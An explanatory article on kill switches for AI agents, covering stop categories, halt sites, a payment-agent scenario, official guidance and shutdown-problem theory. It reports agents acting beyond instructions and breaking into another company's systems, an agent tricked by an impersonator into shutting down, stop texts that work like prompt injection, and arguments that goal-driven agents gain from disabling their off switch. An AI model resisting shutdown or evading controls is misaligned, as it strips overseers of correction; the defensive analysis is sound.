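# Kill switches for AI-driven software: when to halt a system and how to investigate afterwards

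## What is a kill switch, and when does AI-driven software count as stopped?

A kill switch is any mechanism that lets someone outside a system's own decision-making stop it from acting. On a factory floor, it is usually a red button beside the machine. AI-driven software, meaning a program that lets an AI model decide or act, seldom has anything so simple. In July 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, a day after OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged that AI under test had broken into another company's computers. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explained that a company would have to disable or throttle a number of technical processes, rather than use a physical switch. Which processes those are, and how anyone can tell that they have stopped, depends on how the software is built.

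### From a model's output to a sent email

Suppose a small company uses an assistant to answer customer emails, and a customer asks for a refund. A program combines the message with the company's standing instructions and the customer's earlier correspondence, then passes it all to an AI model, a trained network that turns an input into an output. Here the output is text that includes an order to send a particular reply to a particular address. The reply is not sent until the program finds the order in the text, logs in to the company's mail account with a credential (a password or digital key), and hands the reply to the mail server, which delivers it.

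The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) similarly writes in *The Law of Stop* that a model asked to send an email "emits a request and nothing more", and that whether the email is sent depends on the program that holds the account.

The application is everything built around the model: instructions, program code, tools, permissions, memory and data. The system is the model and application running together. A system is an agent if it takes a series of actions through tools with little human involvement. This is a matter of degree, so an assistant that drafts replies for an employee to send is barely an agent, while one that works through the inbox overnight, pays refunds and schedules follow-up messages clearly is.

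Control of such a system is usually split between two companies. The provider trains the model or serves it to others. The operator, which EU law calls the deployer, runs the system for its own purposes. The provider can cut off the model but has no control over the system's access to the operator's mail account. The operator can revoke that access but cannot alter a model that runs on someone else's servers.

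An external stop is possible because the model only requests actions, and ordinary software executes them. If the model produces text refusing to shut down, the text does nothing until a program acts on it. Perez argues that revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop that program whatever the model produces. The trade publication TechTarget similarly advises keeping the switch in a separate layer of control, outside the model's reasoning loop. An instruction telling the model to stop when asked is therefore not a kill switch, since it works only if the model's output complies. Perez's argument holds as long as the agent cannot change the controls, and an assistant with permission to issue itself new credentials has partly escaped them.

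### Slowing, pausing, halting, reversing, withdrawing

Suppose the assistant starts paying refunds that company policy forbids. The mildest response is a throttle, which slows or limits the system, for example by capping the number of payments per hour. The forbidden refunds continue, but at a lower rate.

A pause suspends work so that it can resume from the same point. TechTarget describes a "session quarantine" that suspends one problematic thread or queue without crashing the agent, so that the operator can correct the fault and let the work resume. A halt goes further and stops the whole system or a named part of it. The most drastic form ends the running processes, drops the network connections and revokes the keys. A person may order a halt, or a circuit breaker may impose one automatically when a measurement such as spending passes a limit. The observation that justifies a halt is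 its trigger, which is best chosen in advance. A halt ordered when nothing was wrong is a false halt.

In a rollback, the operator restores an earlier version of the model, the application or the data, which does not necessarily stop anything. This may remove the fault and repair the company's own records, but customers will still have any emails they have already received.

When a provider withdraws a model from the market, every operator loses it at once. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, three days after Fable 5's public release. Perez recounts that the models came back in stages and were redeployed worldwide on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the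 method of bypassing safeguards that the government had cited. An operator whose email assistant ran on Fable 5 would have lost the model on June 12, but the assistant's mail account, credentials and any messages already scheduled would have stayed as they were.

### What engineers mean by a stop

Machine builders have had to define emergency stops precisely for decades. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard known as ISO 13850, defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers and that overrides every other function in every operating mode. It must work at all times. Once triggered, it stays active until a person deliberately resets it. No start command may take effect before then, and the reset itself must not start the machine. Each stop device has a "span of control", the predetermined section of machinery that it covers.

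The most demanding clause requires the designer to arrange the stop so that the person at the button doesn't have to think about the consequences before pressing it. The consequences have to be worked out at the design stage, because the stop must also create no additional hazards. Few operators of AI agents could honestly promise their staff such a stop. Someone who has to work out which payments a halt will leave incomplete is likely to hesitate.

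A companion standard, IEC 60204-1, sorts the ways a machine can stop into three categories. The wording here follows Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls. The software counterparts are an analogy, since the standard covers the electrical equipment of machines. According to TechTarget, AI kill switches have no overarching design standard.

A Category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately, without controlling how the machine comes to rest. For the email assistant, the operator kills the running program and revokes its credentials at the same time. This is quick and doesn't rely on the program to shut itself down, but it may leave a refund recorded in the accounts that hasn't reached the customer.

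Category 1 is a controlled stop, in which power stays on until the machine comes to rest and is then cut. The assistant would accept no new work, finish or cancel the current refund, and record its progress before the operator revoked its credentials. This leaves cleaner records, but it delays the stop and relies on a program that may itself be malfunctioning.

Category 2 is also a controlled stop, but power remains available afterwards. The software counterpart is a paused assistant whose program is still loaded and whose credentials are still valid. According to *Stop Category*, a reference page from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, engineers may use categories 0 and 1 when there is danger but must keep category 2 for changes of operating mode. The same caution seems right for software, because a person or a bug that lifts the pause gives the assistant back its full access.

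### Why a halted system can still do harm

A safe state is the condition in which a halted system does no further harm, including through what it has left unfinished. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt in a safe state, but it doesn't define the term. Older technologies show why safe states vary from system to system, and Perez compares three of these technologies with AI agents.

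A stopped escalator is safe, but a sudden stop can throw riders forward. Ordinary halts therefore use a "glide stop", which on the Washington metro brought the escalator to rest within 60 inches, and the button that stops it at once is for emergencies only. A chemical plant is harder to stop because the running process itself controls heat, pressure and reactive material. Cutting the power carelessly may cause the release that the halt was meant to prevent. So engineers define the safe state in advance, along with the order of steps that leads to it. In a common design, losing power or signal also moves the plant towards that state.

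Stopping a train is difficult because of what is around it. On current carriages, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if someone pulls it at a platform. Between stations, the train keeps moving and the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. Controllers must also account for the trains behind.

| | How an abrupt stop can do harm | What a good stop needs | Who can act |
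|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Riders fall | A gentle stop for routine use, an immediate one for emergencies | Anyone present |
| Process plant | Heat, pressure or toxic material escapes | A fixed sequence ending in a defined safe state | Qualified operators, regulators, courts |
| Railway | Passengers are stranded and following trains are at risk | Coordination between crew, signals and controllers | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers respond |
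| AI agent | Transactions stay half finished while scheduled tasks go ahead | Sequence and coordination across several parts of the system, with proof that the stop command is genuine | Provider, operator and infrastructure company, each for its own part |

Agents combine these difficulties and add others. A halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. It also has several halt sites, which are places where someone can stop it, such as a credential, a server or the model service. Stopping it at one site may leave activity running at another. A sufficiently capable agent may also circumvent the stop, which an escalator cannot do. Software is easier to stop in one respect, because it has no momentum or stored pressure, and an operator can often reverse a half-finished database transaction with little loss. That advantage does not extend to effects outside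 the operator's own records.

A stopped system can be unsafe if it depends on other equipment that has also been shut down. In July 2013 a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept under pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and fire killed forty-seven people. ISO notes that some auxiliary equipment, such as brakes or the magnets that grip a workpiece, may have to keep running through an emergency stop. For the email assistant, the equivalent might be the program that matches refunds against payments, which an operator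 could stop by shutting down every process.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped, then started driving again with her underneath.

A safety feature caused the second movement. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's software chose after a collision whether to pull over out of traffic or stay where it was, based on factors such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. That night the software classified a frontal collision as a side collision and commanded the car to pull over.

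*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timing from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The car reached zero speed 1.78 seconds after impact and began to accelerate at 1.83 seconds. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. At 5.8 seconds the software detected wheel slip, though not its cause, and began slowing the car, which came to rest at 8.8 seconds. Without that response, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. Remote staff in Arizona were connected within five seconds, by which time the car was already pulling over.

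The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the term means only a stable stopped condition and does not guarantee that the risk is minimal. Pulling over is often sensible, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is also a hazard. The error was to let the software choose the safe state based on its own mistaken assessment of the crash, with no outside check before the car moved. Koopman argues that the situation called for at least an override from the remote staff first. The standstill at 1.78 seconds would not qualify as an emergency stop under ISO 13850, which was not written for road vehicles, because the car started again without a manual reset. The final standstill was not a safe state either, because a tyre was resting on the pedestrian's leg.

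Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless units and reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed put. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise had ceased operations by then. The update dealt with this crash, but staying put is not safe everywhere, because a car that stops on a railway crossing ought to move.

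### A working definition of "stopped"

These cases support defining AI-driven software as stopped when it takes no new actions, the operator has accounted for actions already in progress, and it cannot restart without permission from someone outside the system.

An in-flight action is an instruction already issued but not yet completed when the halt takes effect. If the email assistant has told the mail server to send a message at nine the next morning, the server will send it even if the assistant has been shut down. Accounting for that message means knowing it is scheduled and either cancelling it or deciding to let it be sent. It does not require undoing everything the assistant has done, which may be impossible.

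The third condition rules out automatic restarts as well as those caused by a mistaken click. Server software often includes a supervisor program that restarts anything that crashes. The supervisor treats a killed assistant as a crashed one, so the halt may last only seconds. A scheduled job can also restart the assistant overnight.

By this definition, an assistant may stop producing output within a second of the order but still not count as stopped for hours, while staff trace its payments and messages. In an emergency, the operator should first block new actions and restarts, then trace actions already under way.

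## Where can the software be halted, and what does each halt leave running?

AI-driven software usually runs on machines belonging to at least two companies, so turning off one machine stops only part of it. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that a company can shut down individual servers, but a powerful AI system runs across many computers and can't be shut off from any single point. Perez identifies six places to halt the software: the model's output, the interfaces to tools, the application's server, the model's servers, the processors and the power supply. In a system that makes payments, how much each halt misses can be measured by how much money still goes out.

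### A payment agent at 13:59:30

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The model reads each invoice and outputs an order to pay it, and the application adds the order to a queue. Once a minute, a dispatch program takes the next order from the queue and submits it to the bank. The bank settles the payment six minutes later, when the money reaches the recipient's account. Each payment is for $250, and the first went out at 08:54. At 13:59:30 an employee sees money going to the wrong accounts and presses the stop button.

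At that moment the bank has settled 300 payments, worth $75,000, and is still processing six, worth $1,500. Another 40 orders, worth $10,000, are waiting in the queue, and the last will go out at 14:39 unless something stops the queue. All 46 unsettled payments are in-flight actions, but the company still holds 40 of them and the bank has the other six, so the two groups need different treatment.

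### What each halt site stops

The provider can stop the model from generating text for this customer, and then no more invoices become payment orders. But the dispatch program is ordinary software that runs without the model, so the 40 orders already in the queue still go out on schedule.

The application acts on other systems through its tool interfaces, in this case a connection to the bank's payment service. The operator controls these interfaces, and cutting this one keeps the 40 orders in the queue. Perez warns that a program may respond to a lost tool by retrying, using a substitute or sending the task through another channel. An agent that also has a company card, or can email payment instructions to a bookkeeper, could still spend money. The model also keeps reading invoices and adding orders, and every queued order will go out if someone restores the connection before clearing the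 queue.

Either the operator or a cloud company controls the application's server. Shutting down the server stops the dispatch program, but it can start again on another machine, perhaps automatically. If the queue is in a separate database, the new copy continues with the next order. If the queue was in the server's temporary memory, the shutdown erases it, which prevents the payments but also destroys the list of what the agent was about to pay.

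A provider can also shut down the servers that run the model. This stops the model for every customer those servers support, so a provider is unlikely to do it to stop one company from paying the wrong accounts. It also wouldn't stop the queue, because the dispatch program runs elsewhere and has already received the orders in it.

The model's servers run on specialised processors, which a chip maker or a regulator might in principle control. But Perez points out that export controls govern who can acquire such chips, not how they operate afterwards. The power supply belongs to a utility or a data centre, and the effect of cutting it depends on which building loses power. If the application's server loses power, it sends nothing, though an abrupt cut may damage the logs. If only the provider's data centre loses power, the dispatch program keeps running.

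The table assumes that the operator does nothing else and that the bank settles the six payments it already has.

| Halt site | Who usually controls it | Money that still goes out after 13:59:30 | What is left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | Provider | $11,500 | The application, with 40 orders to send |
| Interfaces to tools | Operator | $1,500, or more if the agent has another way to pay | The model and the application, still adding orders |
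| Application's server | Operator or cloud company | $1,500, or $11,500 if the program restarts | The model, and perhaps the stored queue |
| Model's servers | Provider | $11,500 | The application, with 40 orders to send |
| Processors under the model | Chip maker or regulator, in principle | $11,500 | The application, with 40 orders to send |
| Power supply | Utility or data centre | $1,500 if the application loses power, $11,500 if only the model does | Anything in other buildings |

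The operator should therefore act at the tool interfaces and the application's server, which lie between the orders and the bank. The operator should cut access to the bank first, because this also keeps any copy of the program that starts elsewhere from reaching it. Stopping the model also helps, because it keeps the queue from growing, but on its own it saves none of the $11,500.

Systems with several agents can also be halted at the channel the agents use to communicate. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's test agents exchanged messages through a shared store of software components that they were meant to read but not modify. Perez acknowledges that his list of six halt sites omits this one.

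### Payments that the bank already has

None of the six halts recovers money already gone. Perez calls effects that a halt does not undo "the blind spot of stop" and includes sent messages, placed orders and altered records among them.

Staff may still be able to stop some of the six payments that the bank is processing. One settles every minute from 14:00 to 14:05. If the bank accepts cancellations and staff send theirs at 14:02:30, they stop the last three, worth $750. Before the agent goes into service, staff need to know whether the bank accepts cancellations and whom to contact.

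A sudden halt can also leave a payment in doubt. If the operator kills the dispatch program after it has submitted a payment but before the bank's acknowledgement arrives, the company's records don't show whether the bank received it. Sending it again could pay the supplier twice. To guard against this, the program usually attaches a unique reference to each payment before submitting it. Staff can then ask the bank whether it received a payment with that reference, and the bank can reject a second payment that carries it.

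A wrong payment that has settled needs a compensating transaction, a new transaction that offsets the completed one. Rolling back the company's database would not return the money. The company might ask the recipient to return it or, if the recipient is a regular supplier, deduct it from the next invoice. The accounts then show both the mistake and the correction. Compensation doesn't always work, since the recipient may refuse or may have spent the money.

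Compensation also has to wait until staff know what went wrong, whereas the halt does not. Suppose they discover that the agent switched to an outdated list of bank details at 12:54. Of the 303 payments that eventually settled, 240 went out before then and were correct. The other 63, worth $15,750, need compensation. Reversing all 303 would also take back the 240 payments that the company owed. The 40 queued orders rely on the outdated list too, so staff should correct or delete them before anyone reconnects the bank. They should issue the corrections from a separate account with its own spending limit, so that they don't have to restore the halted agent's access.

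An operator can leave less to compensate for after a halt by delaying when actions become final. Perez proposes leaving time for an authorised person to intervene, for example by holding a transfer before settlement, keeping a deletion recoverable or holding a message until it is released. If the bank had settled payments after an hour instead of six minutes, the same cancellation at 14:02:30 would have left nine wrong payments to recover instead of 63, but every supplier would have waited an hour. Perez would delay only actions whose potential harm justifies it, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.

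### Building the switch

A stop button works only if the operator has already put controls between the model's output and the outside world. Much of the official advice on these controls comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber-security agencies published jointly in May 2026. The agencies are from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

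One recommendation is for developers to give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and for a central registry to list every authorised agent. Services then refuse access to any agent not in the registry. Separate identities let the operator stop one agent without stopping others. If a payment agent shared a bank login with a payroll program, revoking the login would also delay salaries, so staff might hesitate to revoke it.

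The agencies also advise replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when the job is complete, so that a forgotten copy of the agent soon loses its access. Revoking a key may not cut the agent off, because some services check the key only at login and then leave the session open. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that August 2026 advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts open sessions, as well as keys and permissions granted through other accounts, towards the damage an agent could do.

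The next place to halt the software is a gateway, a program that every tool call must pass through. The agent sends its request to the gateway, which checks it, adds the bank credential and passes it on, so the agent never holds the credential. The operator can then refuse payments in one place, however many copies of the agent are running. The Five Eyes agencies recommend checking permission at a central point for each request. If a system checks only at start-up, an attacker can exploit what they call a stale "allow" decision, a permission that was valid when the system checked it but that it hasn't rechecked since.

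The gateway works only if the agent cannot bypass it. NVIDIA recommends blocking all outgoing network connections except those on a short approved list, enforcing the block with controls the agent cannot reach, and keeping passwords and keys away from the agent.

The simplest control inside the gateway is a flag, a stored value that records whether payments are allowed. The stop button changes it to "no". Because the flag is outside the agent, restarting the agent doesn't reset it. The gateway has to read the flag before each payment. If it reads the flag only at the start of a batch, all 40 queued orders might go out after a single check that morning. If it checks every five minutes and last checked at 13:59, four more payments go out before the next check at 14:04.

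A flag also depends on the stop order getting through. A lease works even when the order doesn't, because it is a permission that expires unless a service outside the agent keeps renewing it, and the gateway checks that it is still valid. With a five-minute lease, the payment agent cannot make payments more than five minutes after the last renewal, even if the stop button has lost its connection to the gateway. The drawback is more false halts, because an outage in the renewal service also stops an agent that is working properly. A shorter lease stops the agent sooner but makes such outages more disruptive. A lease gives no protection if the agent can renew it itself.

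A person has to switch a flag, whereas a circuit breaker trips automatically. The breaker has three states, with names borrowed from electrical wiring. When closed, it lets calls through and counts failures. If the count exceeds a limit, the breaker opens and blocks every call. After a set time it becomes half-open and lets a few test calls through. It closes again if they succeed and reopens if they fail.

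Software engineers use the pattern mostly to stop programs from calling a service that has broken down. Such failures are easy to count, because the service returns an error or doesn't respond. A payment to the wrong account produces no error, because the bank does what the order specifies. A breaker for the payment agent would have to measure something else, such as the total paid per hour or the number of changed bank details. In the half-open state, each test call is a real payment, and the breaker could restart the agent without anyone's permission, so by the definition in the previous section the agent would never have stopped. For payments, a person should decide when the breaker leaves the open state.

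The last part is to block relaunch. Supervisor programs and scheduled jobs can start a new copy of an agent, and some agents can create further agents to handle part of a task. Finding everything that could start a new copy takes time. Removing the agent's identity from the registry is more reliable, because a new copy may start but cannot obtain credentials. Sub-agents that have their own identities need those removed too. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running.

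With these controls in place, the flag changes when the employee presses the button at 13:59:30. At 14:00:00 the dispatch program submits the next order, and the gateway rejects it. Staff revoke the agent's credentials and open sessions, remove the agent from the registry and disable its schedule. They stop the program itself only after these steps, because killing it earlier might cause a supervisor process to launch a replacement that still had access. By 14:02:30 staff have contacted the bank.

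### When the switch itself fails

All these controls have to work without the agent's cooperation. Even an agent that doesn't resist being stopped may never read a stop message if it is stuck in a loop. The Five Eyes agencies would also prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, so that an agent can't restore any the operator has just revoked.

An agent can also stop too readily. Perez describes how a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. A stop order therefore needs proof of the sender's identity and authority, and something other than the agent should check both.

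Attackers may also target the switch. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the safety controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. According to Perez, investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. If an attacker secretly disabled the payment gateway's flag, the company's stop button would not work.

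More often, part of the switch will break. If the gateway cannot read the flag, it can either refuse every payment or allow them all. Refusing is the better default for payments, since a late payment is easier to correct than one sent to the wrong account. It would be a poor default for an agent that runs a cooling system, where refusing every command could itself cause damage. The default should therefore be set separately for each type of action, so a gateway might refuse payments but still let the agent look up balances.

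The operator also needs a second way to stop the agent, one that shares no parts with the first. If the stop button and the agent's control panel use the same login service, an outage disables both. In the payment example, the second way could be a phone call asking the bank to suspend the company's online access. For agents that control physical equipment, Perez recommends a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password.

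A backup that belongs to another company works only if that company is willing to help. When the Conficker worm spread from November 2008, antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names had to work together to contain it. Perez quotes a participant as saying that this coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". An operator that expects its bank, cloud company or model provider to act within minutes should put that in the contract and exchange emergency contacts beforehand.

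### Official advice on emergency shutdown

The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 recommends that people be able to interrupt an agent during a task, and that an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a human reviewer, but it does not mention a kill switch or an emergency shutdown by name. The agencies also want unexpected behaviour to trigger automatic limits on an agent's permissions, and operators to be able to return to a version known to work. Their main safeguard is to limit what agents can do from the start. They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out the payment agent.

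The NCSC, one of the six agencies, went further on August 20, 2026, when it issued interim advice after several incidents in which AI systems had acted outside their instructions. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*, organisations should be able to "pull the plug" rapidly on an agent that behaves unexpectedly. A month earlier, a government-backed assessment had found 19 instances, across ten test runs, of agents acting autonomously in ways that involved real people or organisations. The most serious was a failed attack on an open-source software project.

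Infosecurity Magazine reports the NCSC's advice that organisations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting the agent's network access and its communication with the model's infrastructure. The first restriction acts at the tool interfaces, and the second cuts the application off from the model. In the payment example, restricting network access would hold back the 40 queued orders, but cutting the link to the model alone would not. The NCSC also advises running the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model separately where possible, which makes it easier to disconnect one without disabling the others.

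The NCSC plans to replace this advice with formal guidance. An organisation can only know whether it could halt an agent "immediately" by measuring how long a halt takes.

### The stand-down drill

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to every system and is no longer doing anything. The article argues that agents should get no system access until they pass, and that the drill must include agents working as a team. OpenAI's July incident supports testing agents as a team, because agents that were meant to work separately had found a way to communicate, and testing them one at a time would not have revealed what they could do together.

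For the payment agent, staff could set up a copy of the system with a test bank account, place 40 orders in the queue, submit six and press the button. The main result is the time from the press to the last new payment, which may come well after the control panel shows that the agent has stopped. Suppose the panel shows this after one second, but a second copy of the dispatch program connects directly to the bank with a credential that expires at 14:10, and submits ten payments worth $2,500 between 14:00 and 14:09. The true stopping time is nine and a half minutes.

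During the drill, staff should also record how long they take to account for every in-flight payment, because the system doesn't count as stopped until they have. They should try the old credentials and sessions to confirm that these no longer work, and leave the system halted overnight to see whether a scheduled job restarts it. It also helps to list anything that stopped by mistake, such as payroll. Staff can then repeat the drill with the main switch disabled to test the backup.

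The SANS Institute, a cyber-security training organisation, suggests questions that fit such a drill. How long would it take to replace every credential, and when did the organisation last do so for real rather than on paper? How long does it take to establish what a randomly chosen service account can reach and what it has done in the past 90 days? If something went wrong on a Saturday, would anyone receive an alert within the hour? A weekend drill would answer the last question.

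Testing a kill switch on an agent that is working normally can miss broken external controls, because the agent may stop when asked. Staff can instead test it on a short script that uses the agent's credentials and keeps sending payment requests whatever messages it receives. If any of these requests reaches the bank after staff press the switch, the switch depends on the agent's cooperation.

### Switches inside the processors

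Some researchers want to build the off-switch into the chips that run AI models. Perez cites James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) as one such proposal. In a report from the same year, Petrie and Onni Aarne describe chip software that would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep working. The authorisation works like a lease, so the chip stops if nobody renews it. Perez notes that the value of this lease depends on who decides whether to renew it and on what evidence.

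In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) assessed how ready such tools are. Their subject is a coordinated halt by governments, not the failure of one company's software. They rate data-centre controls, including kill switches for chips, as highly ready, meaning that there is no technological obstacle. They give a low rating to controls that rely on special hardware features, meaning that the technology lacks working prototypes or that important details remain undefined. They describe all these ratings as preliminary.

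The gap between the ratings is plausible, because switching off chips in a known building is much easier than making chips that refuse to run without permission wherever they are. Barnett and colleagues also stress that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. Neither method would stop the payment agent's 40 queued orders, because they don't depend on the model's processors.

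### Stopping someone else's agent

When a stranger's agent is searching a website for email addresses, the site's owner controls none of the places where the agent can be halted, but can still try to keep it out. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, used its own defences to detect and stop the intrusion by OpenAI's agents before anyone there knew where the agents came from.

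A more ambitious method puts text on a web page to make an agent stop when its model processes the page. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) built the KILLBENCH benchmark to test this. They wrote 550 prompts for harmful tasks, such as harassment, collecting personal data and scanning websites for security holes, and used 250 harmless tasks for comparison.

The researchers tested four kinds of agent: one that worked only with text, one that also processed images, one with standing instructions to disregard any stop signal, and one that ran on a model stripped of its safety training. The models included GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.3. They also tested four kinds of stopping text, which they placed in the second web page that each agent opened.

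Every agent that had not already refused the task therefore received the text. This makes the text look more effective than it would be in practice, where an agent might never open the page or might discard that part of it. The main score excludes agents that refuse the task on their own. If 40 of 100 agents refuse beforehand and 30 more stop as soon as they encounter the text, the score is 30 out of 60, or 50 per cent.

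Website owners have little reason to rely on the four texts. They stopped malicious agents only some of the time, and how often depended heavily on the underlying model. All four also stopped agents doing harmless tasks, so a shop that used one would interfere with its customers' shopping assistants while some malicious agents carried on. Lee and colleagues offer the texts as a baseline for further research, not as defences ready for use.

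Better stopping texts would also put operators at risk. These texts work the same way as indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent will process. Anyone who had a text that reliably stopped agents could halt the payment agent by putting that text in an invoice.

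## Will the software accept being switched off?

The switches described so far work without the agent's cooperation. Revoking a credential, for example, stops an agent whatever text its model produces. Cooperation still matters in practice, because a controlled stop relies on the agent to wind up its own work and because external controls are safer when the agent has no reason to work around them. Whether it has such a reason is a question for decision theory, where an agent "prefers" an outcome if its program ranks that outcome higher when selecting an action, with no implication that it has feelings.

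### Why a goal can count against stopping

Suppose the payment agent's program selects whichever action gets the most invoices paid. When the employee presses the button, 40 orders are still in the queue. If the stop works, 40 fewer invoices get paid, so the program ranks that outcome below one in which the stop fails, although nobody programmed the agent to protect itself. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine that has to fetch coffee. The machine will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch becomes a step towards getting the coffee.

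Instrumental convergence is the claim that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that it helps with many single goals but doubts that much follows from this. An agent may have several goals, and one may be to respect what people want. Staying on could serve another goal but defeat this one, so the argument needs assumptions about which goals an agent has and how it weighs them.

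Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make the claim precise by counting states. Shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere else, while the alternatives lead to many states. If a goal is equally likely to reward any of these states, few goals will favour shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) tests this reasoning by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of connected states called Dreamland. By the same count, most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, so telling a dangerous agent about Dreamland would probably be enough to stop it. If that seems implausible because entering Dreamland is hardly different from shutting down, then the number of states is a poor guide to whether an agent would avoid shutdown.

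The payment agent has an incentive to avoid being stopped because its program counts only paid invoices. To remove that incentive, the program would have to count something else.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes an agent that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. If the person reaches for the switch, this is evidence that the agent's plan is bad.

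Suppose the payment agent receives an unusual invoice. Paying it is worth some amount U to the company, but the agent doesn't know U. The agent can pay at once, cancel the payment, or hold it and let an employee decide. Cancelling is worth 0. Paying at once is worth E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Without the employee, the most the agent can expect is the larger of the two, max(E[U], 0).

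Now suppose the employee knows U and never makes a mistake. She approves the payment if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so the company gets max(U, 0) in every case. Before the agent knows her decision, waiting is worth the average of that, E[max(U, 0)]. In each case max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must then be at least as large as E[U] and at least as large as 0, which gives

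E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is never the worse choice, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the invoice is genuine with probability 0.9 (U = +10) and fraudulent with probability 0.1 (U = −20). An employee who errs with probability e stops some genuine payments and approves some fraudulent ones.

| The agent's choice | Genuine invoice (90%) | Fraudulent invoice (10%) | Average value |
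|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay at once | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Wait for an employee who never errs | +10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait for an employee who errs 20% of the time | +8 | −4 | 6.8 |

An error costs 10 on a genuine invoice and 20 on a fraudulent one, or 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 on average. With an error rate of e, waiting is therefore worth 9 − 11e, which exceeds the 7 from paying at once only if e is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

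An agent that is certain of U has no reason to wait for a person who might make a mistake. If it is sure the invoice is genuine, paying is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10(1 − e), which is less for any e above zero. Sometimes an agent is right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

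They also derive a formula for the case where the agent's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the chance of approval rises as U rises, so it measures how well the person's decisions track her interests. C is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because the person has reasons for her decisions, and the second is what it would expect to lose if the switch went off at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

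Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making an agent more unsure than is warranted reduces the value it creates, and that the loss grows more steeply as the agent has more actions to choose from. For example, a payment agent that referred every invoice to an employee would be easy to stop but of little use.

### Where the result breaks down

The inequality itself is hard to dispute. The objections concern whether a real agent would meet its conditions.

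Carey (2017) argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the incentive to obey disappears if the designers specify the agent's model wrongly. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) In the invoice example, suppose a programming error leads the agent to put the chance of fraud at 1 per cent instead of 10. It then calculates that paying at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it defers only to an employee who errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. If she errs 5 per cent of the time, the agent pays without asking. At the true 10 per cent chance of fraud, waiting would have been worth 8.45 to the company, compared with 7 for paying at once. The agent therefore has least reason to respect the switch when its model of the world is wrong, which is also when an operator needs the switch most. A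 commenter on the forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* replies that any method can fail if implemented badly, but grants that some methods are more fragile than others.

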